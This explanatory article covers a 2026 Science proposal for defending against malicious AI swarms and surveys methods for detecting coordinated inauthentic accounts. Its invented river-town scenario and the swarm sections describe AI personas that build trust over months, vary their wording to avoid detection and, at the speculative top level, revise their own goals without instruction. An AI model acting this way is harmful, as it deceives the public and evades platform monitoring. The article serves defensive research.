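# Defences against malicious AI swarms proposed in Science in January 2026

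## What did the authors propose, and against what kind of threat?

Malicious AI swarms are groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as unconnected people and work together to sway opinion. They would be a new form of influence operation, which is an organised effort, usually with a hidden source, to change what a public believes or does. States, political parties and private contractors already run such operations on social media. Many of these operations have relied on paid staff to write posts and on simple programs, or bots, to repeat them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now write the posts, and software agents built on those models can plan, remember earlier conversations and act with little supervision.

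Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe what might follow from that combination and how to defend against it. Their four-page article appeared on 22 January 2026 in the Policy Forum of *Science*, a section for arguments about policy. They ran no experiment for it and report no trial of the defences they recommend. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, and Jonas Kunst, of BI Norwegian Business School, led the work. Their 20 co-authors include Filippo Menczer, who studies social bots at Indiana University; the psychologists Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and Sander van der Linden; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang; and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

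### What counts as a swarm

The authors define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep lasting identities and a memory of what has happened to them;
2. pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
3. adjust as they go to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies;
4. need very little human oversight;
5. can operate on more than one platform.

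In an invented example, a river town will vote in six weeks on a tax to rebuild its flood barrier. A landowner who would pay much of the tax hires a contractor to help defeat the measure. Using an ordinary botnet, the older method, the contractor sets 300 accounts to post the same sentence about wasted money with the same link, and to like each other's posts. The volume pushes the sentence up the town's feeds for an afternoon. A moderator can then find all 300 accounts by searching for the sentence.

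With a swarm, the contractor supplies a goal and the agents decide what to say. One persona (the invented identity under which an agent posts) has spent three months in the anglers' group as a retired bus driver who grumbles about parking. Another is a mother who asks about school lunches on a parents' page. In the first week, the bus driver worries that the works will close the river path, and the mother wonders what else the money could buy. Only the school budget gets replies, dozens of them, so by evening personas in several groups are posting about it, each in its own words. When a real engineer posts flood maps, one persona thanks her, concedes a point and asks about the cost. No two posts match, and many contain no false statement.

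A resident who reads these groups comes away thinking that half the town has doubts, when the doubts belong to one landowner. This is synthetic consensus, a false impression, created by fake accounts, that many independent people agree. It matters because, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, citizens take their cue more from what their peers seem to think than from evidence. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation that employs one of the authors, also puts this illusion at the centre of the danger, ahead of false content, in its announcement of the article, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*.

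Suppose that fifteen neighbours each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the works will run over budget. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 79 per cent of the time, so a resident does well to listen to them. If one contractor writes all fifteen opinions, the resident has heard only one source, and it has a stake in the answer. The authors likewise argue that the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled judgements can beat those of experts, depends on the judgements being independent.

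The flood-barrier case also shows the main difficulty for any defence. Residents who really dislike the tax would post heavily in the same six weeks and borrow each other's arguments. The authors concede that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and are hard to tell apart from swarms.

Some of the other harms they describe do not depend on changing anyone's mind. A swarm could direct so much seemingly spontaneous abuse at a journalist or local official that the target withdraws from public life. Operators could flood the web with fabricated chatter so that future language models are trained on it. The authors think this has begun, and cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose hundreds of near-duplicate sites attract few human readers and seem designed for the programs that collect training data. Steady doubt about courts or electoral commissions could make it easier to postpone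 a vote. People who suspect that much of what they read is artificial may retreat into private groups, which can be safer and better run but expose their members to fewer opposing views. The authors say the extent of all these harms depends on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts.

### The defences

The published article contains at least fourteen distinct measures, some argued over several paragraphs and some named in half a sentence.

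| Defence | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Always-on detection | Platforms scan live traffic for accounts whose coordination is statistically unlikely, and outsiders audit the detectors. |
| Market enforcement | Advertising markets and app stores drop platforms that do not comply. |
| AI shields | Users who opt in see labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, with a short note on provenance, and can hide or down-rank them. |
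| Simulation | Researchers release AI agents into an artificial social network and use the results to recalibrate detectors. |
| Defensive AI | Under independent oversight, AI agents answer verified manipulation with watermarked messages that name their source. |
| Stronger provenance | Policy-makers encourage passkeys (cryptographic log-ins that replace passwords), cryptographic attestations and shared reputation standards; platforms let verified people post anonymously, recheck them from time to time and perhaps charge a token fee. |
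| AI Influence Observatory | Academic groups, civil-society organisations and multilateral institutions standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. |
| Removal of revenue | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content, discount fake engagement and publish audited bot-traffic figures, while policy-makers disrupt the trade in manipulation services. |
| Disclosure of flagged accounts | Companies promptly reveal when they have flagged an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, and handle false positives. |
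| Researcher access | Platforms give independent researchers useful data in a form that protects privacy. |
| Prebunking | Campaigns teach people to spot manipulation before they meet it; developers "immunise" models in a similar way. |
| Pro-user media | Designers build interoperable services that put users' well-being ahead of viral engagement. |
| Persuasion stress-tests | Leading AI laboratories submit their models to standardised tests of how well they persuade. |
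| Research funding | Governments and technology firms pay for AI-safety research and for independent measurement of misuse. |

The authors do not rank all their proposals, but they single some out. They call detection the first line of defence and count provenance among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They consider defensive AI perhaps the most perilous measure, since a government could use it to suppress dissent. Most of the technical proposals involve judging accounts by how they behave and where they come from, rather than by whether their posts are true. In the river town, a fact-checker would find little to correct, so the defender has almost no other choice.

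None of these measures would stop every swarm. The authors expect attackers to adapt, for instance by training agents to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, and they describe the aim of technical defence as "not foolproof prevention but to raise the stakes for attackers". Attackers should need more resources and more elaborate methods, face a higher risk of discovery and lose more if caught. In a press release, BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder said manipulation should become so costly and fragile that campaigns collapse quickly and stop being profitable.

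Given that aim, an identity check that cuts the contractor from 300 personas to 30, at ten times the price for each, succeeds even though 30 personas remain. But the authors don't estimate what a swarm costs today or how much any defence would add, so they claim only that costs would rise. Raising costs also works better against some attackers than others. A contractor who sells influence for profit will stop when the work is no longer profitable, but a state may have other reasons to continue. A higher risk of discovery is also a weak deterrent for operators who welcome exposure. The authors note that some may, because news that a forum was full of fakes can spread as much confusion as the fakes did.

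The authors also say that politicians and platforms might refuse to act. Domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative content and may not want to restrain a tool that helps them. Platforms earn money from engagement, including engagement by fake accounts. The authors therefore favour legal duties and financial penalties over voluntary promises, but they warn that a government could use badly drafted duties against platforms it dislikes.

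### From preprint to published text

The proposals in preprints of the article, which circulated between May and October 2025, differ somewhat from those in the published version. The versions are easy to confuse. For example, the research repository of City St George's, University of London, labels its copy the "accepted version", but the file contains preprint text, with 21 authors (Ressa is missing) and a row of zeros and ones in place of the article's identifier.

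The proposal for oversight changed most between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues called for an observatory backed by the United Nations, with delegates of member states on its board. It would take in signals from platforms and model providers and issue rapid advisories that ranked incidents by likely harm. In the published article, they propose a distributed network of research groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. It would standardise evidence and speed up a collective response, but they now say it should not impose reputational penalties. A separate multilateral body would investigate only severe cross-border cases. The network can begin without a vote at the United Nations, though it would start with less authority.

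The preprint also called for companies to disclose within 24 hours whether entities interacting with users were human or automated. To comply, a platform would have needed to distinguish people from machines across its whole service, which a good swarm makes difficult. In the published version, the duty begins only once a company has flagged an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, and the deadline is now "promptly". Companies could comply with this version, but they could also avoid having to disclose anything by not looking for such activity.

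The proposal for watermarking also became narrower between the preprint and the published article. A watermark is a hidden signal showing that content came from a particular AI system. The preprint's abstract listed watermarking among the safeguards for AI models, next to persuasion tests and passkeys, which reads as a call to mark model output in general. The body of the preprint developed the idea only for messages from defensive AI. In the main text of the published article, the authors omit the general safeguard and ask for watermarks only on defensive content.

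Other revisions made the article more cautious. The published text formally defines a swarm, whereas the preprint only described capabilities. The authors added strict conditions on any defensive AI and a warning that swarms could corrupt the shared feedback from AI shields by reporting their opponents as fakes. They also expanded the economic measures. They dropped a proposed requirement that developers test the most advanced models for persuasion risk and publish the scores before release, and instead expressed hope in the closing paragraph that laboratories will submit models to stress-tests.

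The main text in *Science* does not call for platforms or developers to label all AI-generated content, although the article is commonly summarised that way. It proposes labelling posts that probably come from a swarm, for readers who have switched on a shield, and watermarking the defenders' own messages. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), in a digest of *The Guardian*'s report, listed "mandatory content watermarking" among the experts' demands. The business school's press release mentions, in passing, stronger labelling of what is AI and what is authentic. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a writer who works on detection argues that AI companies and platforms should watermark and label AI-generated content more aggressively, but offers this as a personal belief.

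The narrower request fits the authors' diagnosis better. They see benign uses for personal AI, such as helping someone who struggles with the language take part in a debate, as long as that person discloses it and doesn't impersonate anyone. A universal label would mark both that person's post and the bus driver's. Readers would learn that a machine wrote the words, but not whether 300 speakers were really one.

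### How far the threat is established

The best-known measurement of an influence operation gives grounds to doubt how much such operations sway people. Before the 2016 presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts, targeted American Twitter users. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that field experiments generally find modest shifts in attitudes, if any, but that sentence does not appear in the published article.

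A sceptic could reasonably argue that if a well-funded state operation had no detectable effect, the hard part of influence may be reaching people who do not already agree, and cheaper or better prose does not obviously help with that. The authors mention trends that support this view: growing public suspicion of unverified content, a move to smaller communities and renewed reliance on accountable news outlets. Platforms also have a reason to intervene before fakes drive their users away, although the authors expect them to aim for a tolerable level of fakes rather than zero.

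The authors reply that the 2016 result reflects the limits of human labour. Employees cost money, work slowly and can test only a few messages, and AI agents would remove those limits. They add that the Russian operation also aimed to spread distrust, so finding no effect on opinions and turnout does not show that it failed altogether. They cite laboratory experiments in which conversations with a language model shifted deep-seated beliefs, and a study of online networks in which accounts that infiltrate a community gain followers there.

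The first part of this reply is persuasive but limited. We can't infer what an adaptive operation would achieve from a study of a human-run one on a single platform, and a persona that has spent months among the anglers could at least reach people whom the Russian accounts seldom reached. But nobody has shown that a swarm in a real community changes votes or beliefs. Experiments in which volunteers agree to talk with a chatbot are quite different from a feed in which the bus driver's posts compete with football and family photographs. The evidence supports treating swarms as a plausible danger of unknown size.

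Whether anyone has deployed one is a separate matter, and here the most careful statement comes from some of the same people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, studied the risks for African countries, with Mali and Ethiopia as cases. Writing in October 2026, before the US midterm elections, they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. To keep weaker cases from passing as swarms, they arranged AI-enabled operations on a ladder of four levels:

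1. In AI-assisted content production, people use models to write, translate or vary messages and do everything else themselves.
2. With coordinated synthetic personas, many accounts keep distinct identities and spread aligned messages, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. In adaptive multi-agent campaigns, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
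4. Goal-revising swarms also alter their own intermediate objectives and reassign tasks among themselves. The authors regard this level as speculative.

The personas in the river town are at the third level. They would reach the fourth if they concluded that the vote was lost and, without instruction, began to discredit the officials who count it. Neither a large volume of AI-written posts nor hundreds of fake accounts that publish one office's messages on a fixed schedule would be a swarm by this standard. The October paper also treats the defining properties as matters of degree. This suits research better than the *Science* definition does, because an investigator can study how much a network adapts without first deciding whether it is a swarm.

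Known cases fit the lower half of the ladder. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 accounts on X, which US authorities exposed in 2024. It reaches the second level at most, unless the accounts also adapted on their own. The October paper cites another state-backed campaign, whose operators published more articles after they adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. That campaign fits the first level, and the evidence shows that its output increased but doesn't show that its influence did.

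Components and prototypes of such swarms exist. Experimenters have shown that small open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, can write short political messages in the voice of a given persona on ordinary hardware. In the October paper, Schroeder and colleagues caution that these results do not establish what a whole campaign would cost, and that the use of these models in coordinated real-world campaigns remains untested. No swarms have been confirmed, but investigators have usually caught networks through copied text and shared timing, which a competent swarm would avoid. The lack of sightings is therefore only weak evidence that no swarms exist, and it is not evidence that they do.

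The danger would also vary from place to place. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English because they have less data to train on, and even fluent text can fail to persuade if it gets local history or idiom wrong. This limits what a swarm could do there without help, but the shortage of data also weakens the automated moderation and detection needed to catch it. A swarm would also reach a smaller share of people directly, since about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide. But those online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who pass stories on to everyone else.

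The October paper expects a mixture of people and machines first. Models would draft, translate and test messages, and people would contribute judgement, local knowledge and the credibility of an established account. In the river town, the landowner might pay forty residents to post a freshly written opinion each morning under their own names. Each account would pass a check that it belonged to a real person, so the campaign could be detected only from the pattern across all forty.

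## How would a detector find accounts that work together but write differently?

A detector can compare what accounts do instead of what they write. The forty residents whom the landowner pays may express his opinions in forty different styles, but they may also link to the same obscure budget document, reply to the same engineer and move to a new subject on the same evening. None of this is odd in a single account. Coordination detection means looking for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent.

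### Why judge behaviour and not truth?

If detection depended on judging the content of posts, someone would have to decide what is true for a whole platform. Schroeder and colleagues consider that role unworkable, although they accept that experts can establish facts and describe professional fact-checkers as remarkably accurate and consistent. A rule against posing as 300 people applies equally to supporters and opponents of a flood tax, and a moderator can enforce it without deciding who is right.

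Fact-checking would find little to correct in the personas' posts, and it would also flag sincere people who repeat false claims.

But coordination can be legitimate, as when trade unions, churches or football supporters agree on what to say and when. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, therefore distinguish coordinated behaviour, which is exceptional similarity in what accounts do, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which by Meta's definition also requires deception, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation. Outsiders can measure similarity from public posts, but they usually can't see who owns an account. In a collection of 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election, Di Marco and colleagues could label accounts only as coordinated, because the data didn't show whether they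 were authentic. So even when a detector doesn't check whether posts are true, someone must still judge whether a coordinated group is hiding something.

### From shared traces to suspicious groups

The method that Schroeder and colleagues cite comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Menczer is an author of both articles. An analyst who follows the method works roughly as follows:

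1. Choose a trace, which is any recorded action that independent people would seldom have in common. It may be a link, a hashtag, an image, a repost or the time of posting. Leave out accounts with very little activity, since a match between two of them would mean little.
2. Connect each account to every trace it has left.
3. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and connect the two accounts directly with a line of that strength.
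5. Delete the weak lines and keep those that independent behaviour would be unlikely to produce.
6. Extract the clusters, which are the sets of accounts that the remaining lines hold together, and inspect them.

The detector relies heavily on giving rarer links more weight. Suppose the river town's groups have 1,000 active accounts. Half have linked to the weather forecast, 50 to an angling page, 50 to a recipe page and only 5 to a PDF of the school budget. One common rule divides the total number of accounts by the number that shared a link, and uses the natural logarithm of the result as the link's weight. The forecast gets a weight of 0.7, the angling and recipe pages 3.0 each, and the PDF 5.3.

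The bus driver and the mother have both shared the forecast and the PDF. The bus driver has also shared the angling page, and the mother has shared the recipe page. The analyst compares these links, not the wording of posts, using cosine similarity, which runs here from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical sharing habits. The two personas score 0.76. Two genuine neighbours score 0.03 if they have only the forecast in common and have each shared two other links about as popular as the angling page. Without the weights, the personas would have scored 0.67 and the neighbours 0.33, so the neighbours would have looked half as suspicious as the personas.

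Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five kinds of trace, all from Twitter.

| Setting | Trace | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on many subjects | Usernames that more than one account had used | Groups of accounts that passed names among themselves |
| Hong Kong protests | Images with nearly the same colours | Three clusters with 315 accounts, posting for or against the protests |
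| US midterm elections, 2018 | The same hashtags in the same order within a day | 32 groups on a single day, the largest with 404 accounts |
| Syrian civil war | Retweets of the same posts | Separate groups that spread messages for and against the White Helmets, a rescue organisation |
| Cryptocurrencies | Activity in the same half-hours | Clusters that appeared to talk up coins before a planned sale |

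The choice of trace determines what an analyst can find. A search for copied text would miss accounts that vary the words around a fixed series of hashtags, but the order of the hashtags connects them. Accounts that only retweet have no text of their own to compare. The image comparison allowed for small alterations, because a cropped or retouched picture keeps most of its colours.

Pacheco and colleagues also checked whether the coordinated accounts looked automated. In two of the three cases they compared, most of the accounts had scores typical of human users, so a tool that examined accounts one at a time would have missed them. Finding such accounts is the method's main advantage against a swarm, because each persona is designed to look ordinary by itself.

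The procedure depends on a good initial guess about which behaviour to compare. An analyst who looks at links will learn nothing about personas that never post any. A cluster is also only as meaningful as the similarities that connect its accounts. If the bus driver resembles the mother, and the mother resembles a real shopkeeper, all three may end up in one cluster even though the driver and the shopkeeper have nothing in common.

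### How much overlap would occur by chance?

In several of their cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 or 1 per cent of links between accounts. Such a cutoff keeps some links even when there is no swarm. A formal test against chance would start from the overlap that two independent accounts would have anyway, but they left such tests to later work.

Suppose each account shares 20 links, picked independently from 1,000 equally popular ones. Any link that one account shares has a 2 per cent chance of being among a second account's 20, so two accounts have 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 links in common on average. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives a probability of about 0.00006 that they have 5 or more in common. If an analyst had picked one pair in advance, finding five links in common would be strong evidence that the two accounts did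 not choose their links independently.

But a detector checks every pair. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so at a rate of 0.00006, about 3,000 pairs would match by chance. That figure is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 1,200, but the problem is the same. A platform that treated every match as suspicious would start with thousands of innocent people as suspects.

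The remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. The more pairs an analyst tests, the less likely a match must be to occur by chance before it counts. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false match by the number of pairs. If that risk is 5 per cent and there are 50 million pairs, a match must have a probability below one in a billion. By the same approximation, this takes 9 common links instead of 5, so the test now misses two personas that share 6 or 7.

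An analyst can instead tolerate some false matches and use clustering to identify them. Chance matches mostly form isolated pairs and short chains, whereas thirty personas that work from one plan may nearly all match one another. But this fails if the threshold for a match is set even slightly too low. If the analyst accepts 4 common links, chance alone produces about 39,000 matching pairs, enough to join most of the 10,000 accounts into one cluster.

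Some real links are more popular than others, which makes chance matches far more common. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 links are popular and that every account takes 10 of its 20 links from those 50. The average overlap rises from 0.4 to about 2.1 links, and more than a million pairs would share 5 or more. Giving rare links more weight reduces the problem but doesn't measure how improbable a match is.

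An analyst can test whether two accounts share more links than chance would produce by shuffling the data. The analyst randomly reassigns links among the accounts many times, keeping each link's popularity and each account's number of posts the same, and records how often the shuffled overlap is as large as the real one. The shuffle should preserve timing too, or everyone who posts the first news of a flood will look coordinated. Even then, an improbable overlap shows only that two accounts are not choosing links independently, which can happen when strangers share an interest such as fishing.

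### Comparing meaning, timing and replies

Swarm personas need not share any links, so recent methods look for other traces, such as similar meaning. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) uses the cosine similarity of embeddings to trace a known false story through posts that tell it in different words. A coordination detector can apply the same comparison without a known story to find accounts that keep making the same points as each other.

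Comparing the meaning of posts brings content back into a method that was meant to avoid it, but only in a limited way. The detector measures whether two posts mean the same thing, not whether either is true.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested the idea on Telegram, a messaging service whose public channels broadcast to subscribers. They took real messages from up to 195 channels, collected during the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, and added 5 to 20 channels of their own, with posts written by a language model. Each added channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the voice of a real channel, plus either one or four that pushed an invented story. Because the researchers had planted the campaign, they knew which channels belonged to it.

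Their detector counted two posts as a match if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other. It then scored each pair of channels by dividing their number of matches by the square root of the product of their post counts. Without this division, big news channels ranked as the most suspicious, because outlets that cover the same war publish many similar reports. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches score 40/400, or 0.1, while two small channels with 14 posts each and 4 matches score 4/14, or about 0.29. Channels in a campaign score high because they devote an unusually large share of their posts to the same message.

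With four campaign posts a day, the method ranked all or nearly all of the inserted channels above the genuine ones. It did equally well when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. With one campaign post a day and a vague story that named nobody, it failed in practice. The inserted channels still scored higher than most genuine channels, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one of them. The bus driver, who complains about parking for three months before he mentions the tax, is more like the campaign with one post a day.

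Timing offers further evidence, but many older detectors use a fixed cutoff, so a one-hour window counts two posts 59 minutes apart as a match but not two posts 61 minutes apart. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues instead reduce the weight of the evidence gradually as the gap grows, so that repeated matches over a long period can still add up. They start from a formula for scientific collaboration, in which a paper with *n* authors adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the tie between any two of them. Under the same formula, a link shared by only two accounts adds 1 to their tie, while a link shared by 101 accounts adds 0.01 to the tie between each pair.

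Iannucci and colleagues also keep hashtags, links, reposts and mentions in separate layers of one network before combining the evidence. This helps because each kind of behaviour has its own pace. People repost within minutes but may take days to answer an argument. On labelled data from past campaigns, their model identified coordinating groups better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

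Layers also help where posts are not mainly text. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) compares TikTok posts by their video, sound and text, and reports clusters of accounts that had similarly constructed usernames and were active only during an election period. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found a dense cluster whose members linked to the same web domains and had usernames that began with the same letters. Such clues come from how an operator creates accounts, so better writing doesn't remove them, though an operator can choose more varied names.

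Other researchers combine signals from text and networks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews several systems, including one that detects fake product reviews by combining embeddings of the reviews with a map of who reviewed what. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for coordination across several platforms, and also measures how varied the language is and whether posts follow the same rhetorical templates. For example, a persona on the anglers' page and another on a video site might share no links or hashtags but structure every complaint the same way.

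Coordination also shows in replies. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2024) studied groups of accounts that reply together to one person's posts to support or harass that person. On Twitter, the main targets were journalists, news media, officials and politicians. The researchers used examples from known operations to train two models, one to recognise posts under attack and the other to recognise the attacking accounts.

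Pote and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case it should flag than to one it should not. Random guessing would get 0.5. The model for posts reached 0.88 and the model for accounts 0.97. They therefore suggest frequent targets could serve as sensors. In the river town, a moderator might watch the replies to the engineer who posts flood maps instead of searching every group for personas. But the models learned from past operations and may not recognise a persona that thanks the engineer and concedes a point.

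### What is "narrative-alignment drift"?

The methods so far compare accounts over a period. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues also want detectors to notice when accounts that used to talk about different things begin to tell the same story, which they call "narrative-alignment drift". They don't explain there how to measure it, but in the preprint they named two tools, streaming topic models and change-point analysis, which would flag shifts in sentiment that happen in lockstep.

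A topic model sorts text into subjects by finding words that tend to appear together. "Barrier", "river" and "contractor" might form one topic in the town's groups, and "lunch", "teacher" and "budget" another. A streaming model updates these topics as new posts arrive. Change-point analysis then tests whether the latest posts on a topic differ from other recent posts on it by more than ordinary variation.

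Lange, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Shift Detection*, show how this works on 795,800 articles from *The Wall Street Journal*. They used the first 12 months to establish 50 topics and then updated the model month by month. For each topic, they compared the current month's word counts with those of up to four previous months. They drew 500 random samples from the earlier words to learn how much difference to expect, and recorded a change when the real difference was larger than 99 per cent of those in the samples.

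Fifty topics over 156 months makes 7,800 tests, and at that threshold chance alone could produce about 78 alarms. Lange and colleagues therefore made the test stricter by also allowing for the gradual drift of language. The test then found 68 changes. Three experts read the articles behind each one and judged that 37 were new narratives, meaning that the story, its characters and its moral had changed. They judged that only the news had changed in the other 31.

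In October 2014, for example, the words "ebola", "drug" and "africa" caused an alarm in the healthcare topic. The experts saw a real shift, from fear of an outbreak in the United States to hope for new drugs and renewed attention to Africa, but no operator was behind it. The test worked as designed, but its result is not evidence for or against manipulation.

The researchers also asked a small language model to separate new narratives from mere news. It reported a new narrative in 60 of the 68 cases and was right 57 per cent of the time, although it correctly explained 31 of the 37 real ones. The model dates from 2024, and a stronger one would probably do better. But a model that tends to report a narrative whenever it is asked to look for one is poorly suited to checking whether residents are following a script.

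Some researchers track how much a topic is discussed instead of the words used to discuss it. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) treats a sustained rise in a topic's share of the discussion as a sign that a narrative is emerging, and checks it against outside indicators of influence. Requiring a sustained rise helps avoid false alarms from one-day spikes, but it delays the warning. In a six-week election campaign, a detector that needs several weeks of data may not report the swarm until after the vote.

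To find a swarm, an analyst would have to apply these tools to groups of accounts as well as to the whole discussion. In the river town, personas in the anglers', parents' and gardeners' groups spend the first week on separate complaints, then all turn to the school budget on Tuesday evening. If the council published the budget at noon that day, many other residents will have turned to it too. The shift is suspicious only if these accounts moved earlier or further than other residents who had seen the same news. To make that comparison, the analyst needs good records of what was in the news and who was likely to see it. The analyst couldn't learn from a newspaper archive whether the comparison would work on a swarm.

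### Why could most of the flagged accounts be innocent?

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a swarm. A detector flags 90 per cent of the swarm accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones.

| | 1% of genuine accounts flagged | 0.01% of genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
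| Swarm accounts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged accounts that belong to the swarm | about 8% | about 90% |

Genuine accounts outnumber fake ones 999 to 1, so with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, eleven out of twelve flagged accounts belong to real people. This happens even though the detector has become no worse at recognising swarms. The platform must cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold before it can trust a flag.

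Researchers often test detectors on data in which coordinated accounts are far more common than they usually are in practice. According to *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), these accounts make up a very small share of the total in most historical operations, while most earlier studies assumed a much larger one. Di Marco and colleagues, for example, built retweet networks from operations that Twitter had exposed and comparison accounts that had posted on similar subjects. In the network for a Spanish operation, 140 of the 275 accounts were coordinated. If the detector in the table, with its 1 per cent false-positive rate, were used on that network, about 99 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be coordinated, compared with about 8 per cent on the platform with a million accounts.

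On Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detector wrongly flagged up to 0.3 per cent of genuine channels when set to catch 80 per cent of the inserted ones in the loud campaigns. If one account in a thousand belonged to a swarm, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct at an error rate of 0.3 per cent. In the hardest quiet campaign, the detector flagged 16.6 per cent of genuine channels, and about one flag in 200 would be correct at the same base rate. These figures give only a sense of scale, because a channel is not a personal account.

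It is also hard to show that a detector's false-positive rate is as low as 0.01 per cent. In a test with 195 genuine channels, one mistake gives an error rate of 0.5 per cent. A platform would need to run the detector on about 30,000 known genuine accounts without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent.

Requiring a second kind of evidence could reduce the number of false flags. If a second test caught 90 per cent of swarm accounts and 1 per cent of genuine ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 100 of the 9,990 genuine accounts flagged by the first test would fail both, along with 810 swarm accounts. About 89 per cent of the remaining flags would then be correct. But the mistakes are usually related. For example, volunteers who repost everything from a campaign's office will match each other in links, timing and meaning.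 A different kind of evidence, such as payment or log-in records, would therefore help more than a third measure of similarity.

### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Genuine groups that resemble swarms are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and they aren't spread evenly across politics. When the detector that compared meanings was tested on the hardest quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 29 per cent of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran. It also flagged 16 per cent of pro-Russian channels and 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones, but no Israeli ones.

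A detector that compared wording had a different bias. During the first two weeks of the war between Iran and Israel, it flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones. The sample included only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to repetition, because channels that relay the same news agencies, or outlets that echo a government, resemble each other without secretly coordinating. They recommend measuring such a detector's errors separately for each community.

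This weakens the claim that judging accounts by their behaviour is neutral. The same rule applies to everyone, but it will flag a movement whose members all repeat a few sources more often than one whose members argue among themselves. The bias also changed with the method, so a platform could favour one side by its choice of detector, perhaps without knowing it.

Ordinary website features also cause errors. Pacheco and colleagues warn that a "share" button can fill in the same text for thousands of unconnected readers, and that members of social movements may coordinate openly. The 404 accounts in their largest hashtag group had all posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent automated messages in favour of stricter gun laws. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but the hashtag network would look the same whether or not their owners had signed up because they supported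 the campaign. Di Marco and colleagues add that viral trends and memes also make strangers act alike.

Tools that judge single accounts have a longer record of disputed results. The best known is Botometer, which Menczer's group developed to score how automated a Twitter account looked. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tracked its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts whose status they knew. They reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2020 that the scores changed over time and were less reliable in German than in English, so even a cautious cut-off counted some people as bots and some bots as people. In 2022, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots based on Botometer scores, and judged none of them to be one.

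In the same year, Menczer and colleagues advised Botometer users not to rely on one fixed cut-off and to compare the scores of whole groups where possible. This helps a researcher judge whether one crowd looks more automated than another, but it doesn't help a moderator who must decide about one account. Schroeder and colleagues also expect some people to exploit the confusion by calling their opponents bots. Even a weak published score would make such an accusation look scientific, which is one reason flagged users need notice and a way to appeal.

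The hardest cases are real people whom a campaign has persuaded. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes how sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state when they believe and repeat a planted story that has passed from social media into the news and back again. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation of Telegram, the detector's false positives included genuine channels that had picked up a campaign's story.

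A resident who read the personas' posts and now complains about the school budget every day may resemble them more closely than anyone else in town does. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that investigators look at how old an account is, how its connections have changed and who influenced whom. In the river town, investigators would find out who raised the school budget first and which accounts took it up only after reading about it.

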